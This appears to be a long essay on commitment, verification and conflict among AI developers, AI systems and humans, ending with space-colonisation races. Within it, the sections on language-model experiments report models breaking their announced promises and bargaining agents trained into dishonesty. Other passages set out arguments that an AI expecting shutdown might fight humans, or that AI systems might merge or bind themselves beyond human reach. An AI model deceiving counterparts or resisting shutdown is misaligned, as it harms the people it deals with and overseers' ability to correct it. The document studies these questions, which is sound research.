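Inspecting an AI developer poses Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in an extreme form, because the access that would prove most about the developer's restraint would also be the most valuable to its rival. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself without the cost of training it, whereas someone who learns the layout of a missile base still has to attack it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

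Companies are not yet good at keeping such secrets, even without foreign inspectors. Diario TI reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Evaluators from a company's own country may be an acceptable risk because they are bound by contracts and courts. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to give the other's officials the same access. Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft alongside talks with China.

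Some checks, such as metering power or counting chips, reveal almost nothing about how a model works. To check workloads, the two sides could jointly design a sealed device that examines the records and reports only whether a run stayed within the limit. Each would worry that the other had tampered with it, so they could build a large batch and let the suspicious side choose at random which devices to take apart and which to install, much as inspectors in the warhead experiment choose at random which detectors to use.

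The kind of limit also affects how much inspectors have to see. Amodei would prefer regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap computing power. He has not proposed any figures. Such a rule would be closer to what people worry about, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But inspectors can't measure a model's capabilities from its electricity use. They have to test the model, which requires more access and would let a rival learn exactly how far ahead or behind it is.

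### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The case for verification is strongest for the largest training runs, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and a site that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to conceal. If a government hid 2,000 chips from inspectors, it would need about four years to complete the forbidden run on them.

Algorithmic progress weakens this argument. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, then in two years the model that once took 29,000 chips 100 days would take about 3,200 chips. The hidden 2,000 chips could train it in a little over five months. After three years, 1,100 chips could do it in 100 days on 1.5 megawatts, which a medium-sized factory might use. To keep blocking the same capability, the parties would have to lower the limit every year and inspect more sites, eventually including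 universities and ordinary businesses.

Secret projects have traditionally needed many people, any of whom might talk. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for 20 employees. As AI systems do more AI research by themselves, a party that cheats has to trust fewer people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing itself encourages secrecy, so each year of competition may leave the parties with less basis for an agreement.

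These objections apply more to some agreements than to others. A slowdown among companies under one government looks verifiable fairly soon, since the government can demand records, send in inspectors and fine violators, mostly with existing technology. A permanent ban between the United States and China looks infeasible for now. It would require monitoring devices that both sides trust and a reliable count of China's chips, and neither government has agreed to work on either.

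During a temporary agreement, such as a six-month pause, 2,000 hidden chips could complete only about an eighth of the forbidden training run, so a cheat would gain little before the pause ended. That may be good enough for rivals who expect to compete for years, but it may not be for those who believe that a lead of a few weeks would let one side win permanently.

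## Would advanced AI systems be able to bind themselves and avoid the failure?

AI systems might have options that companies and governments lack, because software is easier to copy, read and rewrite than an organization is. Clifton suggests that they could inspect copies of each other, and could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty between them.

### A joint successor

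In Powell's two-year example, A attacked because B was growing stronger and would have broken any promise in the second year. Suppose A and B instead hand everything they own to a new AI system that will deliver 1.6 to A's goals and 0.4 to B's. Both do better than in a war, and B can't break the deal next year because it no longer has any power. Since A and B design the system together, they can also make it much easier to inspect than either of them is.

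Leskelä cites a related 2009 proposal by the cryptographer Wei Dai. If AI systems have clearly written utility functions (formulas that score every possible outcome), they could merge these into one. But some merged formulas would leave one side with nothing. Suppose A wants forests, B wants cities, and they have 100 planets between them. A successor that maximises 0.6 × forest planets + 0.4 × city planets would cover all 100 in forest, because each forest planet adds 0.6 to the score and each city planet adds only 0.4. B would never accept that. A weighted formula gives both sides something if some planets suit cities much better than forests, or if each side cares less about extra planets the more it has. Otherwise, the treaty has to fix the shares directly.

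Both sides also need proof that the other has handed over everything. If B keeps a few factories and a hidden copy of itself, the rivalry can start again. Proving a complete handover is harder than proving that a copy is genuine, because each side also has to rule out hidden resources.

### Why AI systems might still fail

Clifton gives three reasons to doubt that AI systems would be able to bind themselves. The first is competitive pressure early in a race. Suppose A and B would each need two months to rebuild themselves in a form the other could read. If both rebuild, they can sign a treaty. If only A does, B gains a two-month lead and may win permanently. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which the rivals would need to commit to rebuilding before they are able to make commitments.

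An AI system may also be able to start a devastating conflict well before it can design a trustworthy successor or understand a rival's inner workings. Until then, it might be little better than humans at solving these problems.

These two obstacles could disappear as AI systems improve, although a war in the meantime could do permanent damage. Clifton's third reason, computational limits, might never go away. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. Even then, the rival might be unable to tell whether the simulated civilisation matched the real one.

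### What each method costs

Leskelä compares several ways for AI systems to make their promises credible. An ideal method would suit many kinds of promise, work with any AI design and leave the deals worth making. She doubts that any method clearly meets all three conditions.

**Transparent designs.** Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI would have an elegant design that an equally intelligent rival could read. Developers instead train large systems that they don't fully understand. AI systems might later rebuild themselves in a simpler form, but limiting themselves to readable designs could make them less capable. Some researchers reply that a task usually has many good solutions, including readable ones, though Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence under competition. Even a readable system could have set a trap beforehand, for instance by arranging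 for other machines to attack later.

If rivals jointly built a central arbitrator, the much larger system that Leskelä imagines for judging their sincerity, no single party could easily bias it. But it would have to stay much larger than the parties it judged, so they would have to keep funding its growth as they grew.

The arbitrator could eventually cost more than the remaining deals would save. Suppose four possible deals would save the rivals 40, 15, 6 and 3, and the arbitrator costs 10 for each deal it judges. The rivals use it for the first two, gain 35 after paying for it, and give up the 9 they could have saved through the others. Leskelä finds this partly hopeful, because when little is left to save, the most valuable agreements may already be in place. The rivals might then need the arbitrator only for a limited time. But the arbitrator can also stop being worthwhile because judging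 becomes more expensive. If the cost rises to 50 a deal before the rivals have made any, they will make none of the four and lose all 64.

**Networks of trust.** Suppose A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together. A and C can then deal through B without building anything new, but trust weakens along a chain. If each link is right 90 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, a chain of three links is right only about 73 per cent of the time. Go-betweens may also want a share. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula that rewards parties for connecting others. If A and C can gain 30 from a deal, but only through B, the formula gives each of the three 10. Some rivals may have no chain of trust between them.

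**Automated enforcement.** A device can make a promise credible if it is simple enough for rivals to see exactly what it will do. In the prisoner's dilemma between two factions, A gains 1 by arming while B holds back. Suppose A puts 4 into an account, and a program pays the 4 to B if sensors detect that A has armed. If the sensors catch half of all violations, A loses an average of 2 by cheating, which is more than the 1 it gains, so it has a reason to keep its promise. But A needs to pledge something it couldn't take back by winning, and in a fight for total control, the winner gets the account too.

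Simple devices are also inflexible. They cannot express most complicated agreements, and Leskelä notes that unusual weather has nearly led to mistaken nuclear launches. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI agents that share agreed rules from those that meet in open environments with no central authority. Shared rules can provide for someone to settle disputes over a faulty sensor, but without them the contract has to work by itself.

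### Deals between AI systems and people

Clifton and Leskelä mainly discuss deals between AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) asks whether humanity could stay at peace with AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with humanity's.

He expects an unusually severe version of Powell's problem. AI systems will probably keep getting stronger, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may speed up their own improvement. Humans would therefore have reason to doubt that an AI would keep to today's terms, and an AI that expected them to attack would have reason to strike first. Some of the things humans and AIs are most likely to negotiate over would also shift power between them. An AI that accepted an off-switch, for example, would have less power in the next negotiation.

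Goldstein also suspects that AI systems and humans would interpret the same evidence differently. If so, each side could still expect to win even after they shared all their information, which is the gap in Fearon's account.

If war did break out, both sides might have trouble limiting it. In Goldstein's example, each gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. Human enemies have found limits that both sides could recognise, such as a coastline, a ban on gas or the sparing of civilians. AI systems may have no civilians to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

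His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, and perhaps a territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems legal rights. They argue that current law would probably trap humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by disempowering or destroying the other. If AI systems could make enforceable contracts, both sides would have more to gain from peace.

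A reader of *Beyond Control*, a post defending such rights, asked what would stop humans from passing a law to confiscate the AI systems' wealth. Another replied that, in Salib and Goldstein's model, repeated trade eventually makes humans so much better off that betrayal would be self-defeating. This incentive protects AI systems only while humans expect the trade to continue, and it does little to protect humans from AI systems that no longer need them. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), humans can gain from trade with an AI that doesn't care about them only while it depends on them enough. If the AI has strong bargaining power, even complete dependence isn't enough. Humans can stop the move to more capable AI after the first period; otherwise they have to bargain again with a stronger AI.

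Human fear of conflict with an AI may also help cause that conflict. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), trust is an equilibrium if the AI would lose by fighting, but conflict is the only equilibrium if the AI would gain or break even. Fighting can look better to the AI if it expects humans to shut it down.

One reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war*, an online introduction to Goldstein's paper, objected that dangerous AI might be more like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein accepts that bargaining models do not apply when one side is vastly stronger. His argument covers only the period before that happens, which could be short if AI improves as suddenly as he fears.

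### When stronger commitment does harm

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose A demands 20 from B and threatens to destroy something worth 50 to B if B refuses. Carrying out the threat would leave A 5 worse off, so if A can't bind itself, B can safely ignore the demand.

Now suppose that A can bind itself and that B will pay with a probability of 70 per cent. The threat gains A 12.5 on average (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5), so A makes it. B's payment only moves value from B to A, but 30 per cent of the time A carries out the threat and they lose 55 together. Their combined loss averages 16.5, compared with nothing if A could not commit. Clifton warns that small improvements in credibility could increase losses from conflict in this way, even if perfect credibility and openness would remove some causes of conflict.

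Leskelä thinks promises to cooperate may be easier to make credible than threats. Many ways to verify a commitment require the other party's help, and the target of a threat has no reason to help prove that the threat is serious. Threats that rely on simple automated devices are an exception, because these devices need little explanation and are well suited to destruction.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a further danger, that rivals may race to commit first. Schelling had already noticed this in human bargaining. In the game of chicken, two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, because the other must then swerve or crash, so both want to do it first. The payoffs below give A's result and then B's.

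| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose each faction can either commit immediately to standing firm or wait. A faction that waits will see any commitment its rival has made and yield to it. If both wait, both yield. But if both commit immediately, neither sees the other's commitment in time to yield.

Let c be the probability A assigns to B committing at once. A expects (1 − c) − 10c, or 1 − 11c, from committing and −c from waiting, so it should commit if c is below 10 per cent. If each thinks the chance that the other will commit is 5 per cent, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting. Both therefore commit and crash, whereas they could still have swerved if they had been unable to bind themselves.

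The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that knows about the clause can exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer to leave it out.

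Even systems that bind themselves only to resist unfair demands can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two that use different definitions of fairness. Suppose A's benefit from a prize equals its share, while B's is the square root of its share. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two benefits, gives A about 67 per cent of the prize. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, gives A about 62 per cent. If A has bound itself to fight for the first split and B for the second, they will go to war over about 5 per cent of the prize.

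*The Commitment Races problem* argues that intelligence may not be enough to avoid this failure. The systems would do better together if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing before its rival does, so they may make their most important decisions while they still know little. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a system could protect itself by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposal might prevent disaster when the systems' demands conflict slightly.

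### Making failure less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Rivals can use one without agreeing on a fair division, as long as they agree on a less destructive way to handle their disagreement.

In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, A and B negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. A demands a 50 per cent share of its values. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each can replace its plan with a program that works as follows:

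1. Make the same demand as before.
2. If the rival doesn't use this kind of program, follow the original plan, including any doomsday device.
3. If the rival does use one and the demands clash, propose that both try to take over without doomsday devices.
4. If the rival proposes the same thing, do that instead.

The two still fight, but the loss is smaller. They could reduce it further by simulating the war and honouring the result.

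Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Before A threatens to destroy something worth 50 to B, B builds a successor that also objects to something harmless, such as A running a simulation of clouds. The successor would pay A 20 to prevent either one 70 per cent of the time. If carrying out the original threat would cost A 5 and running the simulation would cost 4, A will threaten to run the simulation. When the successor refuses to pay, A then runs the simulation instead of destroying something B originally cared about. A's average gain rises from 12.5 to 12.8, and the average loss to B's original goals falls from 29 to 14, all of it from payments to A.

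These benefits depend on the parties not demanding more when failure becomes less harmful. Suppose the factions in a game of chicken arrange to lose 2 each in a crash instead of 10. Committing is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival will commit is below 50 per cent, rather than below 10 per cent. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, the chance of a crash rises from 1 to 25 per cent, and each side's average loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so both are worse off. The change is safe only if they bargain as though each would still lose 10 in a crash.

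The Center on Long-Term Risk treats how a rival could check this as unsettled. One possible test is whether A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part. But A might pass that test by demanding 60 per cent in both cases, even though it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known from the start that B would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether A's demand must also be the same as it would have been with that knowledge.

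It is also unclear when each party would choose to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that parties would do so under certain conditions, but their proof assumes that the parties commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and hold particular beliefs about how rivals who refuse to take part will bargain. The parties might also prefer different improvements, which would give them something new to disagree about.

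Surrogate goals may work only if an AI system adopts them before making other commitments. Developers could rule them out by accident. For example, if they forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, and a war kills everyone who could approve, the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for such cases, though developers would then have to trust the AI to apply it honestly. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

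### What language models do with promises

Recent experiments test the simpler question of whether language models do what they have announced when nothing forces them to. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six single-round games, in groups of three to five. Each model saw what everyone, including itself, had supposedly announced, and then chose privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. They did so 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent when the gain would come at the group's expense.

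However, the researchers assigned these announcements to the models, so a model that ignored one was not breaking its own word. Most of the models' written reasoning showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played each game for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions of each set-up. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move, and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in a game where the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but broke it 61.9 per cent of the time in a game where one player has to volunteer to bear a cost. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of broken announcements ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had privately planned over 90 per cent of the breaches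 before announcing their moves.

Agents sometimes broke their announcements by cooperating more than they had said they would. In one game, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke their announcements more than 96 per cent of the time. But the Llama agents announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, averaging 2.99 points each, while the GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and got 2.00. A binding agreement to order cheap meals would have given each GPT-5.2 agent 3.00 points, a full point more.

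Experience sometimes made models more likely to keep their word. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and 12 to 28 per cent after that. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting gaps in earnings lasted all ten rounds, so the models did not reach a common understanding of a promise through repeated play.

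None of these announcements was enforceable, so the two studies by Shi and colleagues are better evidence of how honest models are by default than of whether AI systems could use contracts or joint successors. The rates they report also vary too much between games to predict what a more capable system would do when the stakes are high. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's program games come closer to binding promises, because each program had to play as written, although the players could replace their programs between stages.

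Evidence about training may carry over better to advanced systems. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied language models that bargain over a price when one side lacks information. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. Training agents to earn more from bargaining made them stronger negotiators but less honest. Training buyers and sellers together made them more aggressive instead of leading them to a cooperative compromise. The results favoured sellers, and the two sides earned less in total than untrained agents had. This pressure comes from what the training rewards, so greater capability would not by itself remove it.

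## Could competition consume most of the resources of the reachable universe?

The largest prize rivals could compete for is all the matter a civilisation could ever reach. The amount is finite because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for any ship to catch. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) puts the maximum reachable distance at about 16 billion light-years.

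Some writers fear that a race to claim the matter in the reachable universe would burn most of it as fuel. Nobody can observe such a race, so the dispute is about the physics of fast travel and how much a small lead is worth.

### Hanson's wave of colonists

Hanson modelled a wave of colonies spreading outwards from one star. Each colony grows for a while on the resources around its own star and then launches probes, which he calls seeds, towards other stars. A seed that lands safely starts a new colony. The model makes these assumptions:

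- Nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed star, so the first seed to land gets it.
- Nothing travels faster than light, and technology has stopped improving.
- Colonists differ in their aims, or can come to differ, and each colony acts on its own.
- The wave has travelled long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but its descendants start later. It can also put more resources into each seed to make it faster or better shielded. Suppose every colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds, two of which survive to found colonies, so the number of colonies at the front doubles each generation. One group could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still leave at least one surviving colony each time. It would pull ahead and become the new front. Other groups could outrun it in the same way, until no group could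 give up any more growth for speed. From then on, only one of each colony's seeds would survive on average.

This outcome can happen even if no colonist wants it. Colonists who would rather stay and build something lasting fall behind, which leaves the front to those who keep moving.

Colonies at the front would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds safer. If every light-year carries the same risk, shielding that halves that risk raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving to one in a million. A million shielded seeds are then worth as much to a colony as a trillion unshielded ones.

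Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A colony in a hurry has no use for resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's mass. He uses the model to explain why astronomers see so much apparently unused matter. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. A wave of colonists that had already passed could have left the stars in this state.

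Despite its title, Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* does not give the fraction of the universe's resources that a race would burn. Its model is compatible with a race burning most of them or less than a millionth. A second, slower wave of colonization might use what the first one left. At 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would still cover about half as much space. Hanson mentions such waves but does not model them carefully, and he leaves out coordination between colonies.

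### Can patient colonists keep up?

A civilisation that wants to use its resources for something other than speed may not have to lose the front to rivals that care only about speed. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that such a civilisation, if patient, could compete as hard as anyone at first and pursue its real aims later. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits Shulman with the first argument of this kind that Assadi knows of.

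He imagined two neighbouring civilisations. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other, like the "locust" that Carlsmith describes, wants only to expand as fast as possible. The first can launch the same kind of probes as the second, with an extra instruction to start creating happy lives once there is little left to claim. The probes already have to carry huge amounts of data for navigation and construction, so the instruction adds almost nothing to their weight. If it slows them by one part in a trillion, then by the time the locust's probes have travelled 10 billion light-years, the first civilisation's probes are a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days. Collisions with dust and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

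This reply depends on colonists being able to reach only a limited part of the universe. If they could keep going forever, even a slightly slower civilisation would eventually lose almost everything. The reply also requires the probes' aims to stay fixed over many generations of copying. Shulman thought this was realistic, because computers can compare copies and correct errors much more reliably than living things can.

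Hanson agreed that patient colonists could end up with a large share if they controlled much of the early front and at first competed as aggressively as everyone else. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Shulman's argument shows how patient colonists could avoid losing the race, but it doesn't show that the race would use few resources. While there is still plenty to claim, patient colonists also have a reason to burn resources for speed. He expected them to burn less as unclaimed stars ran out, because nobody gains by burning the last star when there is nowhere left to go. How much two patient rivals would burn before then depends on how many resources it takes to go faster and how much more they could claim by doing so.

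### What speed costs

Sandberg considered a civilisation that can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency. Suppose it builds its probes from a fraction f of the mass it has available and uses the rest as fuel. If c is the speed of light, the probes can reach a speed of

c × √(1 − f²).

If the civilisation uses half its mass as fuel, it reaches 87 per cent of light speed. Using 90 per cent of its mass raises this to 99.5 per cent, and using 99 per cent raises it to 99.995 per cent. The civilisation can keep gaining speed by using a larger share of its mass as fuel, but the gains soon become very small.

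A probe that has to stop also needs fuel for braking. With a perfect rocket, a probe travelling at 87 per cent of light speed must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload. At 99.5 per cent, it must weigh about 20 times as much. With a fusion rocket, the figure is about 64,000 times even at 87 per cent. Probes might need less fuel if they could brake against magnetic fields in space or, on very long trips, if the expansion of the universe slowed them down.

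Dust and gas also limit a probe's speed. At these speeds a grain of dust hits like a bomb, and the thin gas between the stars irradiates the probe. In Sandberg's calculations, the gas alone would heat a cube-shaped probe one metre across to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed. A long, thin probe could go faster, and a heavier one could carry more shielding. Using more resources can therefore make a probe faster, but only up to a point.

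The resources needed to reach every destination seem small compared with what is available there. Sandberg estimated that the reachable universe offers about 10²² destinations. By his formula, the mass and energy of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each at 96 per cent of light speed. He also found that direct launches over such distances would involve few generations of colonists, so selection would have much less time to act than in Hanson's model.

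A civilisation without rivals would have little reason to go much faster than 99 per cent of light speed. If its probes stop often to regain speed, the distance they can ever cover is roughly proportional to their speed. They could therefore reach about 97 per cent of the volume that light could at 99 per cent of light speed, and 99.7 per cent at 99.9 per cent of light speed.

### Is a smaller lead still worth having?

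The table shows how much extra energy each further step in speed would take, and how much travel time it would save, on a trip of a billion light-years. It is a simple calculation, not a published result, and it ignores braking and the expansion of the universe.

| Increase in speed | Time saved | Increase in kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99c to 0.999c | 9 million years | 3.5 times |
| 0.999c to 0.9999c | 900,000 years | 3.3 times |
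| 0.9999c to 0.99999c | 90,000 years | 3.2 times |

Each step multiplies the energy by more than three and saves only a tenth as much time as the step before. A traveller with no rival would soon stop using more energy to go faster. But if the first probe to arrive keeps the whole galaxy, a lead of 90,000 years is worth as much as a lead of 9 million. Rivals would then be in something like an all-pay auction, in which a tiny advantage wins everything.

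By a similar calculation in Sandberg's report, a group sending probes a billion light-years gains by delaying its launch for a year if the delay makes the probes faster by about a billionth of the speed of light.

But very small leads matter only if journey times are predictable. Suppose repairs, detours and the search for fuel can each add or subtract a million years. A probe expected to be 90,000 years faster than its rival would then win only slightly more often, so tripling its energy would barely improve its chances. The race would be more like a lottery than an auction, and rivals would use less energy.

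Unequal resources can also limit waste. Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place and each can see what the other does, the richer one wins everything. It sends the same probes to the same destinations as the poorer group and uses its extra resources to make its own slightly faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few destinations, but the richer one would see this and do the same. Since the poorer group knows it will lose, it has no reason to burn resources on the race.

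Secrecy changes this, because the richer group can't respond to launches it doesn't know about. It also can't outrun a rival once both have reached the highest speed their probes can survive. At that point, a group might send huge numbers of unreliable probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one gets through first. Sandberg acknowledges that this strategy could use up any amount of resources.

But burning everything at the start is often a poor way to win. In one of his examples, group 1 has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away, travelling at 0.83c and arriving after 240 years. Group 2 has the other 20 per cent and would need 361 years by the same direct route. If it first settles nearby stars and gathers their resources, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. It has to gather for at least 7 years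 but no more than 40. The richer group could use the same strategy, so both have a reason to invest before they race.

### Burning one galaxy to win another

In an online exchange in 2026, Wei Dai and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about how much of the available resources such rivals would use up. Greenblatt thought they would use up a small fraction even if they never negotiated, because sending an enormous number of probes at almost the maximum speed would take only a tiny share of their resources. He stressed that he had not looked into the question seriously and might be completely wrong.

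Dai first replied with an AI-written argument that a rival can always go slightly faster, and that the energy required rises without limit as a probe approaches light speed. Another participant objected that this was not quantitative enough, and that adding another nine to a speed like 0.9999c would hardly matter. They also pointed out that most of the matter lies between the starting point and the farthest galaxies, and that by the time colonies in between had harvested much energy, the front would probably be far ahead.

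Dai accepted that the passage was not conclusive and turned from speed to numbers. Even at the maximum speed, a rival might gain by sending more colony ships, or warships to escort them. He illustrated the idea with two factions, A and B, that each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of its own half, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they have burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

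0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

galaxies. In equilibrium each burns 0.25, which is half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, when a binding deal would have given them 1 each. The competition has used up a quarter of the two galaxies.

Dai's example is a Tullock contest, and its result depends on the assumption that shares are proportional to spending. The losses vary widely with r, which measures how decisive spending is.

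| Decisiveness | Each side burns | Share of both galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.025 of a galaxy | 2.5% |
| r = 1 | 0.25 of a galaxy | 25% |
| r = 2 | 0.5 of a galaxy | 50% |

Greenblatt's view implies that r is very low once each side has built a basic fleet, while Dai thinks extra ships would keep it higher. Neither offered evidence about its actual value, and nobody seems to have calculated it from the physics of probes and defences.

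The result also depends on whether the winners can use what they have won as fuel for the next race. Suppose the two factions compete for 99 galaxies instead of one. At r = 1, each would like to burn about 25 galaxies but owns only half of one, so together they burn all they have, which is 1 per cent of the 100 galaxies at stake. If 99 more galaxies then come within reach, each faction owns 49.5 and burns about 25 of them, so together they lose a quarter of the 198 galaxies now at stake. Colonists who launch directly from home can therefore waste only what they have there, while those who advance in a series of shorter hops can waste more as their territory grows.

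Dai suggested conditions under which there would be many hops. Direct launches might be impractical beyond, say, ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies, and colonists might be able to turn a star's mass into energy quickly, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes. If they have to wait for stars to burn naturally, they can't waste much in a short race, because stars release energy slowly. The Sun, for example, will turn less than 1 per cent of its mass into energy during its whole life.

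A participant who had spent some time on the question used to expect uncoordinated settlement to waste most of the galaxy's resources. He now put the chance at about 30 per cent, partly because colonists could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops. He was less sure about settlement between galaxies, and thought nobody yet had a strong argument either way.

### War over claimed resources

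All of this assumes that the first to arrive keeps what it finds. Sandberg justifies the assumption by arguing that a defender that can turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy its own resources before an invader took them. If it did so, the invader would lose whatever it had spent on the attack.

Threatening to destroy resources before an invader can take them protects them only if the invader believes the threat. Suppose A could use 10 units of resources to invade a galaxy worth 100. If A is certain that B will destroy the galaxy first, A doesn't invade. But if A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of this, its expected gain is 20, which is more than the 10 it would use, so it invades. If that estimate is right, the galaxy is lost to both four times out of five. A nearly credible threat can therefore do more damage than an empty one, because A would have taken an undefended galaxy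 intact.

Threats can also shift resources towards whichever side is less afraid of disaster, even if nobody carries them out. Dai gave the example of a game between A and B that only one of them can win. A gets 3 if it wins, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 if it wins and 0 otherwise. They play as follows:

1. A can gamble, pass or surrender. If it gambles, it wins with a probability of 60 per cent, and otherwise both lose.
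2. If A passes, B has the same three options.
3. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

If A passes, B will gamble, because 60 per cent of 3 is more than half of 3. A would then expect only 1.2, from the chance that B wins. Gambling first would give A an expected 1.8, but surrendering gives it 2, so A surrenders. Nothing is destroyed, but A has lost because it cares about what happens if B wins, and B doesn't care about A.

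Dai also mentioned the possibility that matter is worth more in large amounts. If its value grew with the square of the amount, each half of a galaxy would be worth a quarter as much as the whole, so an even split would lose half the value. Rivals would then have more reason to fight for everything, unless they pooled their resources, which AI systems could do by merging.

Many who write about the distant future expect defence to have the advantage in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80 per cent, and concluded that letting locusts compete freely might lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. This estimate assumes that a locust would take nearly everything if attackers had the advantage and almost nothing if defenders did. Both figures are guesses about who would control the resources, and they don't include the fuel used in the race. Carlsmith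 said he was surprised by how confident people are that defence would have the advantage.

The same commenter pointed out that a good defence might not be enough. Some physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If someone could trigger this collapse, a faction with very few resources could destroy what all the factions are competing for, and defending each galaxy separately would not help.

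### Rivals that value expansion itself

Most rivals can gain from a deal because they would rather keep their galaxies than burn them, but a pure locust has no such preference. Carlsmith adds that it would not agree to limit weapons either, because it doesn't see an arms race as a loss. If light defences can't keep it out, its neighbours have to build large arsenals and cannot negotiate them away.

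Less extreme rivals are easier to make deals with. Suppose a faction values an intact galaxy at 100 and one burned for speed at 60. It still loses 40 by burning the galaxy, so it would accept a reliable agreement to slow down. Its interest in such an agreement disappears only when it values the burned galaxy as much as the intact one. But Carlsmith thinks competition would reward factions for coming closer to valuing the two equally.

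Keeping locust-like values from gaining power might require restricting reproduction, military growth or settlement, which could itself lead to tyranny or stagnation. It also wouldn't stop locusts from another civilisation. Carlsmith doubts that there are any within reach, and thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations is that life is very rare.

He also questions whether a universe of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight one another, and they might be conscious. Turning a galaxy into fuel may therefore be a complete loss to its previous owner but a smaller loss overall, if the locusts' lives have value.

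### What could end the competition

Assadi treats the settlement of space as an example of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. An earlier example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders. If it is unavoidable without any of them, its probability is at least

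P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

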